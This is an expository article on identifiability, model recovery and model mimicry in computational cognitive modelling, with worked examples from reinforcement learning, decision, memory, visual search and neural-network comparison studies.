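Researchers call a model sloppy when its eigenvalues differ by orders of magnitude, so that large changes in some combinations of parameters barely affect the data. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) suggests a cutoff, with the largest eigenvalue more than about 1,000 times the smallest. The two early choices meet this cutoff easily, even though α and β are structurally identifiable. Sloppiness and non-identifiability are different properties, and the eigenvalues also depend on how the researcher writes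 the parameters, as *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) explains. Using α and β instead of their logarithms in the example raises the ratio from 7,200 to about four million without changing the model or the data.

### Profile likelihood

The Fisher matrix describes the likelihood only very close to one point. The profile likelihood follows it over a parameter's whole range. To calculate it for β, the researcher fixes β at a series of values and refits everything else at each one:

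PL(β) = max over α of LL(α, β)

The 95 percent confidence interval contains every β at which the profile log-likelihood is within 1.92 log units of its maximum. If a parameter is well determined, its profile drops below this threshold on both sides of the maximum. If it is structurally non-identifiable, its profile is flat, because adjusting the other parameters can always offset a change in it.

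A practical failure of identifiability often flattens the profile on only one side. Suppose a participant always picks the machine with the higher estimated value. Low values of β fit badly because they predict mistakes the participant never made. Above a certain point, raising β changes the predicted choices so little that the profile levels off. The data therefore give β a lower limit but no upper limit. With more trials, the participant might eventually make a mistake, which would set an upper limit.

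Wieland and colleagues prefer profile likelihoods to the Fisher information matrix for nonlinear models and show that the matrix can be misleading. For one parameter, it gave a finite confidence interval although the profile never crossed the threshold on one side. For another, it suggested structural non-identifiability when the problem was only practical. Profiles also allow asymmetric intervals, and reparameterizing the model does not change their conclusions. They require more computation because every point needs a new fit, but this is rarely an obstacle for a learning model with two or three parameters.

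Bayesian fitting can hide non-identifiability. If the data determine only the product βρ, a prior on β and ρ will still produce a well-behaved posterior for each, but only the prior determines how the product is divided between them. Wieland and colleagues accept such priors only when they are based on real knowledge about the parameters.

### A well-recovered curve with poorly recovered parameters

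Fengler, Govindarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Likelihood approximation networks (LANs) for fast inference of simulation models*, trained neural networks to approximate the likelihoods of decision models that have no convenient formula. In these models, noisy evidence drifts up or down until it reaches one of two boundaries, which determines the choice and the response time. In one version the boundaries move closer together as time passes, so that people settle for less evidence the longer they take. Their height follows a Weibull curve:

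B(t) = a · exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

where a is the starting height, λ sets when the boundary falls and k sets how abruptly it does so. (The article uses other letters for λ and k.)

From simulated data sets, Fengler and colleagues recovered the drift, the starting point and the time taken by seeing and responding well, but the boundary parameters a, λ and k less well. They suspected the model more than the method, because the same method had recovered the parameters of a model with fixed boundaries almost perfectly, and those of one with linearly falling boundaries nearly as well. In two data sets with especially bad estimates, they found that the fitted model still reproduced the choices and response times almost exactly. The fitted boundary lay close to the true one over the range of observed response times but was less accurate outside it.

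Suppose every response comes within two seconds. With either λ = 7 and k = 4 or λ = 5 and k = 5, the boundary is still at about 99 percent of its starting height after two seconds. By six seconds it would be at 58 percent with the first pair and 8 percent with the second, but no response takes that long. The data show that the boundary stays nearly level for two seconds, which many pairs of λ and k predict.

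Fengler and colleagues therefore advise researchers to interpret the curve B(t) instead of its separate parameters. If the curve hardly changes within the observed range, a model with a fixed boundary may be the better choice. In a recovery study that compared only λ and k with their true values, this fit would have counted as a failure, even though it recovered everything about the boundary that could be learned from the data.

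### Fixing or combining parameters

The simplest remedy is to estimate only what the data determine. For β and ρ, a researcher can report their product or set ρ to 1, which leaves the fit unchanged. Setting ρ to 1 is harmless for predicting choices, but it affects comparisons between people because any differences in how much participants value the reward will appear in β.

van Maanen and Miletić demonstrated the danger on data from an earlier experiment of theirs, which related decision-making to the ability to reproduce time intervals. They used the linear ballistic accumulator, in which evidence for each option rises at a steady rate during a trial and the first option to reach a threshold wins. This model also needs one fixed quantity to set its scale. When they fixed the noise in the rates, people with more precise timing appeared to have higher thresholds. When they fixed the threshold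 instead, the same people appeared to gather evidence for the wrong answer more slowly. Both versions fit equally well and are consistent with each other, since one measures thresholds relative to noise and the other measures speed relative to the threshold. A psychologist who saw only one of them could easily tell the wrong story about what makes a good timer. They recommend stating such units explicitly.

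### Changing the experiment

A different experiment can separate parameters that the original one could not. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (Kostanian and Beklaryan, 2026) studies a model in which students' mastery of a topic grows with practice and decays through forgetting. The effect of practising at intensity p is proportional to A(1 − exp(−gp)). If every session has intensity 1, we can't distinguish A = 1 with g = 1 from A = 0.731 with g = 2, because both give 0.632. At intensity 2 they give 0.865 and 0.718, so varying the intensity separates A from g.

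Kostanian and Beklaryan proved that, for two topics, all the parameters are identifiable if the schedule includes rest periods and periods of practising each topic alone at varying intensity. The proof assumes that mastery can be observed continuously and without error. In their simulations, measurement errors of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 made the estimates wrong by 18 percent, and errors of 0.05 made them wrong by a factor of more than 30.

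Ordinary records of students' work lack such a schedule. When the researchers fitted the model to 25,000 students, the topics' estimated forgetting rates had a correlation of 0.83 with their difficulty, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model had measured forgetting. The researchers then kept every student's real schedule and simulated answers in which all topics had the same forgetting rate. The estimated rates still had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty. When they simulated true rates that varied independently of difficulty, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true rates. Even 25,000 students were not enough to make up for a schedule with few long breaks and almost no variation in intensity.

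Parameter recovery can fail even with a good schedule. In simulations with rests and two practice intensities, the first parameter values tried made forgetting so hard to see in the answers that the recovered rates were nearly unrelated to the true ones.

In the decision models of Fengler and colleagues, adding conditions of different difficulty improved the estimates of the parameters those conditions shared. But the larger data sets contained the smaller ones, so some of the improvement may have come from having more trials.

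### Adding a second kind of measurement

Response times can separate parameters that are hard to tell apart from choices alone. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (Bera, Fengler and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which people learn which of three buttons goes with each of two to five images. Its model combines slow reinforcement learning with a fast working memory that has limited capacity and forgets. Both usually favour the same button, so it is hard to tell which one produced a correct choice. In the model, though, they lead to different response times. Reinforcement learning makes people speed up gradually, especially when there are too many images to hold in working memory.

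Bera and colleagues replaced the softmax rule with a version of the linear ballistic accumulator and fitted choices and response times together. The joint model has more parameters, but in simulations it recovered every parameter it shared with the choice-only model at least as well, and the learning rate significantly better (p = 0.007). They simulated each model with the parameter values that best fitted the real participants under that model, so the true values may have varied more for one model than for the other, which can by itself affect a recovery score.

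They also fitted the choice-only model to data simulated from the joint model, and it overestimated the learning rate, working memory capacity and reliance on working memory. The same differences between the models appeared when they fitted both to data from real participants. The joint model's estimate of the learning rate was lower in people with schizophrenia than in healthy volunteers (0.0045 against 0.0073), a difference that a choice-only analysis of the same people had missed.

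The simulated comparison assumes that people work like the joint model, so Bera and colleagues also tested both models on choices they had not used for fitting. After the learning blocks, when working memory could no longer help much, participants saw pairs of images and had to pick the one that had earned more reward. The choice-only model overpredicted their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, as it would if its learning rates were too high, while the joint model underpredicted it by 1.9 points. However, the joint model did not predict the test choices significantly better on average, partly because the images in many pairs had such similar values that the two models made similar predictions.

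## Model recovery and the confusion matrix

Often a researcher is unsure which model to fit, as well as what values its parameters take. A psychologist may want to know whether people learn from rewards or just repeat their recent choices, so she fits a model of each kind and picks the one with the better score. Model recovery tests whether choosing by score identifies the correct model. The researcher simulates data from each candidate in turn, fits every candidate to every simulated data set, and counts how often the best-scoring model is the one that produced the data.

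### Scoring five models

The log-likelihood alone is a poor score, because a model with more parameters will almost always fit the same data better. Wilson and Collins use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which includes a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = −2 LL + k log T

Here LL is the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, k is the number of parameters and T is the number of choices. The model with the lowest BIC is preferred. (The article's formula has an extra logarithm in front of LL.) With 1,000 choices, log T is about 6.9, so an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than about 3.5 to lower the BIC. Cross-validation is an alternative that fits each model to part of the data and scores it on the rest, but it is awkward when every choice depends on the ones before it.

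The results go into a confusion matrix, with one row for each generating model and one column for each selected model:

C(i, j) = p(model j wins | model i generated the data)

Every row adds up to 1. If selection were perfect, the matrix would have 1s on its diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

Wilson and Collins built such a matrix for five models of the task with two slot machines:

| Model | How it chooses | Parameters |
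|---|---|---|
| 1 | At random, possibly with a bias towards one machine | 1 |
| 2 | By win-stay-lose-shift, with some random choices | 1 |
| 3 | By Rescorla-Wagner learning and the softmax rule | 2 |
| 4 | By repeating its recent choices, whatever they earned | 2 |
| 5 | By a combination of Models 3 and 4 | 4 |

They simulated each model 100 times, with 1,000 choices per simulation and new random parameter values each time. The inverse temperatures came from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which made many of the simulated participants choose quite erratically. BIC selected Model 1 for all 100 data sets that Model 1 had generated, but it selected Model 5 for only 30 of the 100 that Model 5 had generated.

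### How far to trust a winner

These figures seem to suggest that a win for Model 1 is trustworthy and a win for Model 5 is not. In fact the opposite is true. Someone with real data knows which model won and wants to know which one generated the data, whereas the confusion matrix gives the probabilities in the other direction. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(i generated the data | j won) = C(i, j) p(i) / Σₖ C(k, j) p(k)

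where p(i) is the probability of model i before seeing the data. If all the models are equally probable beforehand, these terms cancel, and the calculation amounts to dividing each entry of the confusion matrix by the total of its column. Wilson and Collins call the result the inversion matrix. In their example, a win for Model 1 means that Model 1 generated the data with a probability of only 54 percent. For a win by Model 5, the corresponding figure is 97 percent.

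The column totals explain the reversal. Model 1's own entry is 1.00, and 1.00 divided by 0.54 is 1.85, so the other four models must contribute about 0.85 to its column. Model 5's own entry is 0.30, and 0.30 divided by 0.97 is about 0.31, which leaves only 0.01 for the others. In numbers of data sets:

| | Model 1 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins on its own 100 data sets | 100 | 30 |
| Wins on the other models' 400 data sets | about 85 | about 1 |
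| Share of its wins that are correct | 54% | 97% |

Model 1 wins so often on other models' data because a noisy learner behaves much like a biased guesser in this task. A Rescorla-Wagner learner with β = 1 and a low learning rate soon settles into picking the better machine on about 65 percent of trials. Model 1 makes the same prediction if its bias towards that machine is 65 percent. The learner differs from it only during the first few trials and in small fluctuations afterwards, and capturing these differences often improves the log-likelihood by less than the 3.5 units needed to justify a second parameter.

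Model 5 has three more parameters than Model 1 and two more than Model 3 or Model 4, so it is selected only when learning and repetition both clearly improve the fit. Many of the data sets simulated from Model 5 probably didn't meet this standard because one of the two inverse temperatures happened to be close to zero. Data from the other models almost never met it by chance.

The 54 percent also depends on the assumption that all five models are equally common. If only one participant in twenty chose at random and the rest were split equally among the other four models, a win for Model 1 would be correct only about 20 percent of the time. If half of the participants chose at random, it would be correct about 82 percent of the time. The 97 percent for Model 5 is imprecise because it rests on about 31 wins, and two more false ones would have lowered it to 91 percent.

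The penalty for extra parameters can also cause poor model recovery, so Wilson and Collins suggest trying a different one. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 per parameter instead of log T, so an extra parameter needs to raise the log-likelihood by only 1. With AIC, Model 5 would win on more of its own data sets but also on more of the other models', so a win would be weaker evidence that Model 5 generated the data.

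### Recovery at realistic levels of noise

Wilson and Collins then repeated the simulations with 1 added to every inverse temperature. About 63 percent of the values in the first set would have been below 1, and now none were. The models became much easier to tell apart, although the task, the number of choices and the selection rule stayed the same. A researcher who simulated only consistent learners could therefore report excellent recovery for an experiment in which real participants choose erratically.

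*Category-like representation of statistical regularities allows for stable distractor suppression* (Seitz and Sali, 2025) measured how much this matters in a real experiment. Its 17 participants searched six spaceships for the one with a different shape. On half of the trials, one of the other ships had a distracting colour, and on two-thirds of those trials it appeared in the same location. Participants responded faster when the distractor was in that location than when it was elsewhere, so they had learned to suppress that location.

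Seitz and Sali compared nine models of this effect, including three accounts of the learning. In the accumulator model, suppression of a location grows gradually with the number of distractors seen there. In the reinforcement-learning model, prediction errors raise or lower the suppression. In the categorical model, people fully suppress the location that has had the most distractors and treat all the others alike. Another model had no long-term learning, only priming by the previous trial. They used hierarchical Bayesian inference, which fits all the participants and compares all the models in one procedure. The categorical model came out best with a probability of 1.00.

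They then ran 30 simulations of each of these four models. When they added random variation of only 50 milliseconds to the response times, the procedure recovered the accumulator model in 70 percent of its simulations and the other three models in every simulation. Next they raised the variation to the level that the models had left unexplained in real participants. The procedure then attributed most of the data from the accumulator and reinforcement-learning models to the categorical model or to a near-copy of it that starts afresh in each block of trials. It recovered the categorical model in 67 percent of simulations and attributed most of the rest to the near-copy.

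A second experiment had 84 participants and more than twice as many trials per person. For the half of the participants whose distractor probabilities stayed constant, recovery of the categorical model rose to 100 percent. But the categorical model also won nearly every time on data from the accumulator and reinforcement-learning models. If all three models are equally probable beforehand, a win for the categorical model therefore means there is only about a one-in-three chance that it generated the data, despite its perfect recovery rate.

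Seitz and Sali do not claim to have ruled out the other two kinds of learning, whose distinctive effects may be too small to detect in such noisy data. But their simulations make priming alone an unlikely explanation, because when the priming model generated the data, model comparison favored the categorical model in one of 30 simulations for the first experiment and in none for the constant group of the second.

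### Neural networks as models of human judgement

Some cognitive scientists use entire neural networks as candidate models, reasoning that a network trained on photographs may represent objects much as people do. They usually judge a network by how well it predicts human responses. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used model recovery to check whether the network that predicts best is also the right one.

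They worked with a large public collection of odd-one-out judgements called THINGS. Each participant saw three photographs, drawn from a set of 1,854, and picked the one least like the other two. The candidates were 20 vision networks with a variety of architectures and training methods. To get predictions from a network, Avitan and Golan took the activations x from its last layer before any output layer and multiplied them by a matrix W. They defined the similarity of two images a and b as

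S(a, b) = (xₐW) · (x_bW)

and the probability that someone picks a from the images a, b and c as

p(a) = exp(S(b, c)/T) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the same exponential over all three pairs of images, which makes the three probabilities add up to 1. If b and c are similar, a is probably the odd one out. The temperature T controls how random the choices are. The matrix W stretches, shrinks and mixes each network's features to match the data, and has almost 17 million entries for the network with the widest layer.

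The recovery study had five steps:

1. Fit W for each network to 4.5 million human judgements.
2. Adjust T until the network's simulated choices are as variable as people's. When about 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets of images, each person agreed with the majority of the others 67.8 percent of the time.
3. Pick one network as the generator and simulate its judgements of new triplets.
4. Fit W again from scratch for all 20 networks, including the generator, using only the simulated judgements.
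5. Compare the networks' accuracy on simulated judgements of images that were not used for fitting. Recovery succeeds if the generator is the most accurate.

Without the second step, the simulated judgements might have been more consistent than human ones, which would have made recovery look too easy. Avitan and Golan tested 18 data sizes, from 50 to 4.2 million training triplets. For each size, they ran 600 simulations, using each of the 20 networks as the generator with 30 random sets of triplets.

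Guessing would identify the generator 5 percent of the time. Recovery was below 20 percent with a few thousand triplets, below 50 percent with 100,000, and below 80 percent with 4.2 million. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, recovery levelled off at about 70 percent. In that larger set, the winner had the same type of architecture as the generator, either convolutional or transformer, in only 70 percent of simulations.

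### Why the generator loses on its own data

The analysis often wrongly picked a version of OpenAI's CLIP as the network that had generated the data, and four networks ranked worse than second on average on data they had generated themselves. These mistakes did not appear to come from differences in the number of fitted weights, which varies greatly between networks. Recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 features, so that W always had 250,000 entries.

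They found two other factors. One was how much fitting a network to human judgements changed its geometry, meaning the pattern of distances between its representations of the images. They measured this as 1 minus the correlation between the distances before and after fitting. The change was 0.17 for the CLIP network and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-V2, one of the networks whose own data was often fitted better by another network. Fitting moved all the networks towards a similar, more human-like geometry, which made them harder to tell apart.

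This also suggests that a generator can lose to another network when it has been heavily altered. The fourth step then has to recover a large transformation from noisy judgements, and the fitting procedure penalises any W that does more than rescale the original features uniformly. A network that was fairly human-like from the start needs a smaller transformation, so it may end up closer to the target than the generator.

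The other factor was the effective dimensionality of the generator's features after fitting:

ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction of the features. Ten directions with equal variance give a value of 10, and if one direction has nearly all the variance, the value is close to 1. It was 16 for the CLIP network and 218 for EfficientNet B7, another network that often failed to win on its own data. A plausible reason for the effect is that more directions are harder to estimate from the same number of judgements.

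Avitan and Golan regressed the generator's lead in accuracy over a rival on these factors, using 11,400 generator-rival comparisons. The lead was smaller when the generator had a higher effective dimensionality (standardized coefficient −0.46). It was larger when the rival's geometry changed more (0.50) and smaller when the generator's own geometry changed more, though this last effect was about half as strong. The evidence is better for geometry than for dimensionality, because the effect of dimensionality was no longer significant when they used a different measure of it, while the effect of geometry remained. A further limitation is that all of the comparisons involve the same 20 networks.

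The simplest remedy is to give W less freedom, but this makes predictions worse. Averaged over the 20 networks, accuracy on the human judgements was 43 percent with the original features, 49 percent when W could only rescale each feature, and 55 percent with the full matrix. But recovery got worse as W became more flexible. A researcher who cared only about accuracy would choose the full matrix, but with that matrix, no network predicted the human judgements significantly better than all the others.

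Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the networks disagree, restricting W in biologically justified ways, or building networks that need less adjustment. They expect misidentification to be common in other sets of networks of this size, but caution that the trade-off may be more or less severe for brain recordings.

### The same question without noise

Model recovery can be difficult even when the responses contain no noise. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) had earlier run a similar test without noise in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. Neuroscientists often rank networks by how well they predict recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. When Han and colleagues compared a range of networks this way, very different architectures scored nearly the same in three of the four brain areas. Either the networks modeled those areas equally well, or the scores could not distinguish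 them.

To find out, they replaced the monkey with an artificial network of known architecture. The candidates covered six architectures, including convolutional networks, a transformer and a recurrent network, in which signals also travel backwards. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target. It was an exact copy of the target in one case, and had been trained from a different random starting point in the others.

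Han and colleagues used linear regression to predict the activations of 3,000 units in each layer of the target from each candidate's activations. The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of three of the targets. For example, the recurrent network CORnet-S was the best match for some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. A neuroscientist who trusted the scores would have inferred feedback loops that did not exist. This mistake is a realistic risk, because an earlier study that Han and colleagues cite used such scores as part of its case for recurrent processing in the visual system.

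They also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y contain the two networks' activations, with one row per image, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA has no weights to fit. It ranked the right architecture first for every target they tested, though some wrong architectures came close. To measure the margin, they defined an identifiability index:

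(score of the right model − mean score of the others) / (score of the right model + mean score of the others)

If the right model scores 0.9, the index is 0.06 when the others average 0.8 and 0.5 when they average 0.3. The index varied with the kind of images shown to the networks, so a poor result may be partly due to the choice of images.

Both studies found that a flexible comparison can select the wrong network, and the success of CKA fits the trade-off that Avitan and Golan later described. The two studies' success rates are not directly comparable. Han and colleagues had exact activations from thousands of units, while Avitan and Golan had only one noisy choice among three images per trial. But Avitan and Golan's candidates always included the network that had generated the data, which should have made the task easier.

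### When the true model is not on the list

In all of these tests, the candidates included the generator or its architecture. With data from real people, this is very unlikely. Wilson and Collins call this problem "the elephant in the room", because model comparison can only find the best of the models that someone thought to include. The problem might seem to make model recovery irrelevant to real data.

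The objection doesn't help a procedure that fails the test, because if it often misses the right network when that network is available, there is little reason to trust its ranking when the network is missing. The 70 percent success rate for types of architecture is also discouraging, since it suggests that the winner may not even resemble the right network. Han and colleagues also tested cases where the target's own architecture was not available. According to Avitan and Golan's summary, CKA then did not distinguish well between convolutional networks and transformers, and linear regression did only somewhat better.

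A procedure that passes is more seriously affected. The 97 percent for Model 5 assumes that one of the five listed models generated the data. Suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance that people use some unlisted mechanism, with the five models sharing the other 50 percent equally. Suppose also that Model 5, as the most flexible candidate, would win on 60 percent of data sets from the unlisted mechanism. The probability that Model 5 generated the data after it wins is then

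0.1 × 0.30 / (0.1 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.09

Nobody knows the correct values for the unlisted mechanism, so the 9 percent is only an illustration, but it shows how much the 97 percent depends on the list being complete. Avitan and Golan describe recovery within a closed set of models as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable comparison.

### Recovering a model by automated search

One response is to search for new models instead of relying on a fixed list. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* describes AUTO-PSYCH, a system in which AI agents write cognitive models as short programs, criticize the best one so far and propose replacements. The system starts from a few published models and also chooses the stimuli for each new experiment. The paper applies it to three tasks: judging which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random,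 working out which object a speaker means, and guessing which numbers belong to a set after seeing a few examples.

Before collecting any data from people, they removed one published model from the starting set and used it to simulate the participants. The system then had to find it again. They repeated this five times for each held-out model in the coin-flip task, three times in the number task and twice in the task about speakers, where the system worked only with existing stimuli. To score the result, they compared the best model found with the true one over all possible stimuli:

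RMSE = √(mean of (predicted probability − true probability)²)

A score of 0 would mean identical predictions. The system's best model was consistently closer to the true model than the best of the remaining published models, even after the researchers fitted those models to the same simulated data.

The published models may have been in the AI agents' training data, so recovery could partly reflect memory. The researchers also tested four "alien" models for the coin-flip task, unlike any in the literature. In one, a sequence counts as more random the more heads it contains. Recovery was generally even better for these models, which makes memory a less likely explanation. But the researchers ran each alien model only once, and they suggest that these models may have been easier to find because they are simpler.

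Calculating the error over all possible stimuli is a demanding test of prediction, because a model cannot pass it by fitting only the stimuli that the system chose. But the researchers did not score whether the recovered program had the same structure as the true one. A program with a different mechanism, or with extra parts that never affected its output, would get a perfect score if it made the same predictions as the true program.

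Superfluous parts did appear when AUTO-PSYCH later modelled real people. Its best model of how people interpret a speaker had 17 parameters, while the starting models had at most seven. One mechanism in the model made an object more or less noticeable depending on whether its picture was in colour or monochrome. None of the pictures were monochrome, so removing that mechanism did not change the model's fit.

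## Model mimicry

A program written by AUTO-PSYCH could show model mimicry, which means reproducing the true model's data through a different mechanism. The mimicry is exact if, for every setting of one model's parameters, the other has a setting that gives every possible data set the same probability. Inverse temperature and reward sensitivity could substitute for each other in this way within a single model, and entire mechanisms can too. Neural networks raise a similar problem, since different algorithms can compute the same function. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish exact mimics, but a different measurement or a new experimental condition sometimes can.

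Mimicry is approximate if two models' predictions differ by too little to detect in the available data. In Wilson and Collins's study, the biased guesser that won on many of the noisy learners' data sets was an approximate mimic, because the two models could have been distinguished with enough data.

### Searching one item at a time or all at once

The classic case of exact mimicry comes from research on search, in which a person looks for a target among several items in a display or in memory. Psychologists want to know whether the person processes the items serially (one after another) or in parallel (all at once).

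Suppose that a person processes two items, A and B, in parallel. The time each one takes is random and exponentially distributed, with a rate of 2 per second for A and 1 per second for B, so A takes half a second on average and B takes one second. An exponential time has no memory, which means that however long an item has been in progress, its remaining time has the same distribution as at the start. Three things follow:

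1. The probability that neither item is finished by time s is exp(−2s) · exp(−s) = exp(−3s). The first completion therefore has an exponential distribution with rate 3.
2. At every moment A is twice as likely to finish as B, so A finishes first with probability 2/3, whenever the first completion happens.
3. The remaining item then continues at its own rate, 1 if it is B and 2 if it is A.

Now consider a serial model that starts with A with probability 2/3 and with B with probability 1/3. Its first stage has rate 3 whichever item it starts with, and its second stage has the remaining item's rate. The probability density for A finishing at time s and B at a later time t is

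Parallel: 2 exp(−2s) · exp(−t)

Serial: (2/3) · 3 exp(−3s) · exp(−(t − s)) = 2 exp(−2s) · exp(−t)

The same calculation works for the other order. Both models take 1.17 seconds on average to finish both items, and they agree on every other statistic of the finishing orders and times. In the serial model, item B takes a third of a second on average when it comes first and a full second when it comes second. A psychologist might find that implausible, but no record of finishing times could be evidence against the model.

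Psychologists have long inferred serial search from response times. In 1966 Saul Sternberg found that the time people took to search a memorised list rose in a straight line with the number of items. A serial model predicts this, since every extra item adds the same average time. A parallel model in which each item is processed as fast as if it were alone predicts a curve that flattens out. Finishing times vary randomly, so adding items makes the last one finish later on average, but by less and less. Sternberg's straight lines were good evidence against that parallel model.

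They were not evidence against parallel models with limited capacity. Suppose that a parallel process has a fixed total speed of 25 items per second, which it always divides equally among the unfinished items. With eight items, each one runs at an eighth of full speed, and when one finishes, the other seven speed up. The average time between completions is always 40 milliseconds. If every processing time is exponential with a mean of 40 milliseconds at full speed, the average times to finish all the items are as follows, in milliseconds:

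| Items | Serial | Parallel, each item at full speed | Parallel, fixed total speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 4 | 160 | 83 | 160 |
| 8 | 320 | 109 | 320 |

Researchers have also checked whether response times rise half as steeply with the number of items when a target is present as when it is absent. A serial search that stops at the target should produce this ratio, because it checks about half of the items on average. The parallel process with a fixed total speed predicts the same ratio, because the target is equally likely to finish in any position.

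Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, says that he and others had pointed out such mimicry by the early 1970s. He concludes that a rising line shows only that capacity is limited, whereas a flat line can be strong evidence for parallel processing. Some researchers had defended the serial interpretation of rising lines as simpler. Townsend replies that the lines sometimes flatten with practice, and that a parallel process gaining capacity is a simpler explanation for this than a serial process becoming parallel. Researchers kept making the inference from slopes anyway, and Lentz, He and Townsend (2014), in *A new perspective on binaural integration using response time methodology*, were still explaining why it fails.

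### Bootstrap cross-fitting

Most pairs of models are not exact mimics, and simulation can measure how closely one imitates the other. Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*, introduced a method for this called parametric bootstrap cross-fitting. To compare models A and B on a data set, the researcher does the following:

1. Draw observations at random from the real data, with replacement, to make a new data set of the same size.
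2. Fit both models to it.
3. Simulate one data set from fitted model A and another from fitted model B.
4. Fit both models to both simulated data sets, and record A's log-likelihood minus B's for each.
5. Repeat all this many times, and plot one histogram of the differences for data that A generated and another for data that B generated.
6. Calculate the same difference for the real data, and select the model whose histogram makes it more probable.

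Selecting the model with the better fit puts the dividing line at zero, which is often the wrong place. Suppose A is more flexible than B. When A generated the data, A fits better by 10 log units on average, with a standard deviation of 3. When B generated the data, A still fits better by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If A fits the real data better by 3 units, a simple comparison selects A, even though a difference of 3 is about 12 times as probable when B generated the data, assuming both histograms are roughly normal. A confusion matrix would show that A often fits B's data better, but it counts only which model fits better, so it would not distinguish a lead of 3 from a lead of 15.

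The method also has a version that skips the first two steps and draws the parameter values from ranges chosen in advance. Schultheis and Naidu (2014), in *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, tested both versions on three models of forgetting, in which the probability of recalling something after a time t is

(1 + t)^(−a), (b + t)^(−a) or (1 + bt)^(−a)

The first is a special case of each of the others, with b = 1, so in principle it can never fit better than they do. Schultheis and Naidu simulated data from each model in 54 situations that differed in features such as the amount of data and noise. The version with preset ranges consistently recovered the true model more often than picking the best-fitting model did. The version based on the real data was rarely better than picking the best-fitting model and often worse.

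A likely reason is that the second step fits both models to the same data. A flexible model with the wrong mechanism then takes on parameter values that make it resemble the right one, and the two histograms overlap. Drawing parameter values from preset ranges avoids this, but the result depends on the ranges, and a researcher who includes values that no real person has may measure mimicry that isn't relevant to real people.

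### Landscaping

Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004), in *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, developed a related technique called landscaping. They simulate 1,000 data sets from one model, fit that model and a rival to each, and plot the two log-likelihoods against each other. Each dot is a data set, and dots on the diagonal are those both models fit equally well. They then repeat the process with data simulated from the rival, because one model can mimic another without the reverse being true.

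They applied it to a question that a century of experiments had failed to settle, namely what curve memory follows as it fades. Two of their four candidates were a hyperbolic model and a sum of exponentials:

y = a / (a + tᵇ)

y = a₁ exp(−b₁t) + a₂ exp(−b₂t) + a₃

Here y is the proportion of items remembered after time t. The second formula describes two memory stores that fade at different rates and a third that lasts. On 72 earlier data sets, the sum of exponentials fit better than the hyperbolic model, with an average log-likelihood of −31 compared with −38, but it has five parameters and the hyperbolic model has two.

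With the design of one 1925 experiment, the hyperbolic model beat the sum of exponentials by only 4.5 log units on average when the hyperbolic model had generated the data. When the sum of exponentials had generated the data, it beat the hyperbolic model by 23.5 log units. The experiment could therefore have given clear evidence for the sum of exponentials but probably not for the hyperbolic model.

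The models were easier to distinguish in experiments with more trials per delay. In two experiments that each tested memory after six delays, the average advantage of the sum of exponentials on its own data was 3.9 log units with 280 trials per delay and 94 with 1,728. Across all 25 designs, distinguishability correlated at 0.85 with the number of trials per delay and barely at all with the number of delays. In 12 of the designs, no model had an average lead of more than 10 log units over any other on its own data, so these experiments had little chance of distinguishing the models.

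Researchers can also plot real data in a landscape. Of the 77 data sets that Navarro and colleagues examined, 70 to 81 percent were typical of both models, depending on the pair compared. Even a good design can produce such data, because two models that generally make different predictions may still make similar ones about the result that occurred. If a data set lies far from the dots of both models, the landscape suggests that neither generated it, even though one will fit it better. Bootstrap cross-fitting would not reveal this if the researcher only asked which histogram was the more probable source. The CPM library, a software toolbox for cognitive modelling, now includes landscaping alongside the confusion matrix.

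### Repeating a choice or learning more from wins

A current dispute about mimicry concerns whether people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. To test this, researchers give the Rescorla-Wagner rule two learning rates:

Q ← Q + α₊(r − Q) if the payout was better than expected

Q ← Q + α₋(r − Q) if it was worse

Many studies have found that α₊ is larger than α₋, which seems to show a kind of optimism. Katahira (2018), in *The statistical structures of reinforcement learning with asymmetric value updates*, argued that a habit of repeating choices can produce the same result.

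A small example shows how. The first learner has α₊ = 0.4 and α₋ = 0.2. The second has a single learning rate of 0.3, but each time it plays a machine, that machine also gains a bonus of 0.05, of which 70 percent carries over from each trial to the next. Both start with estimates of 0.5. After one win, the machine is worth 0.70 to the first learner, and to the second its estimate and bonus add up to 0.70 as well. After one loss, both totals are 0.40, so a single play can't distinguish the learners at all. After two plays of the same machine, with β = 5 and the other machine still at 0.5, they play it again with these probabilities:

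| Outcomes so far | Two learning rates | One learning rate and a repetition bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Win, win | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| Loss, win | 0.668 | 0.657 |
| Win, loss | 0.574 | 0.550 |
| Loss, loss | 0.289 | 0.299 |

When fitted to the second learner, the model with two learning rates can reproduce the repetition only by making losses count for less than wins. Katahira found this bias in simulations and called it a "pseudo-positivity bias". In experiments that also show people what the other option would have paid, the same artifact looks like confirmation bias, a tendency to learn more from outcomes that support one's own choice.

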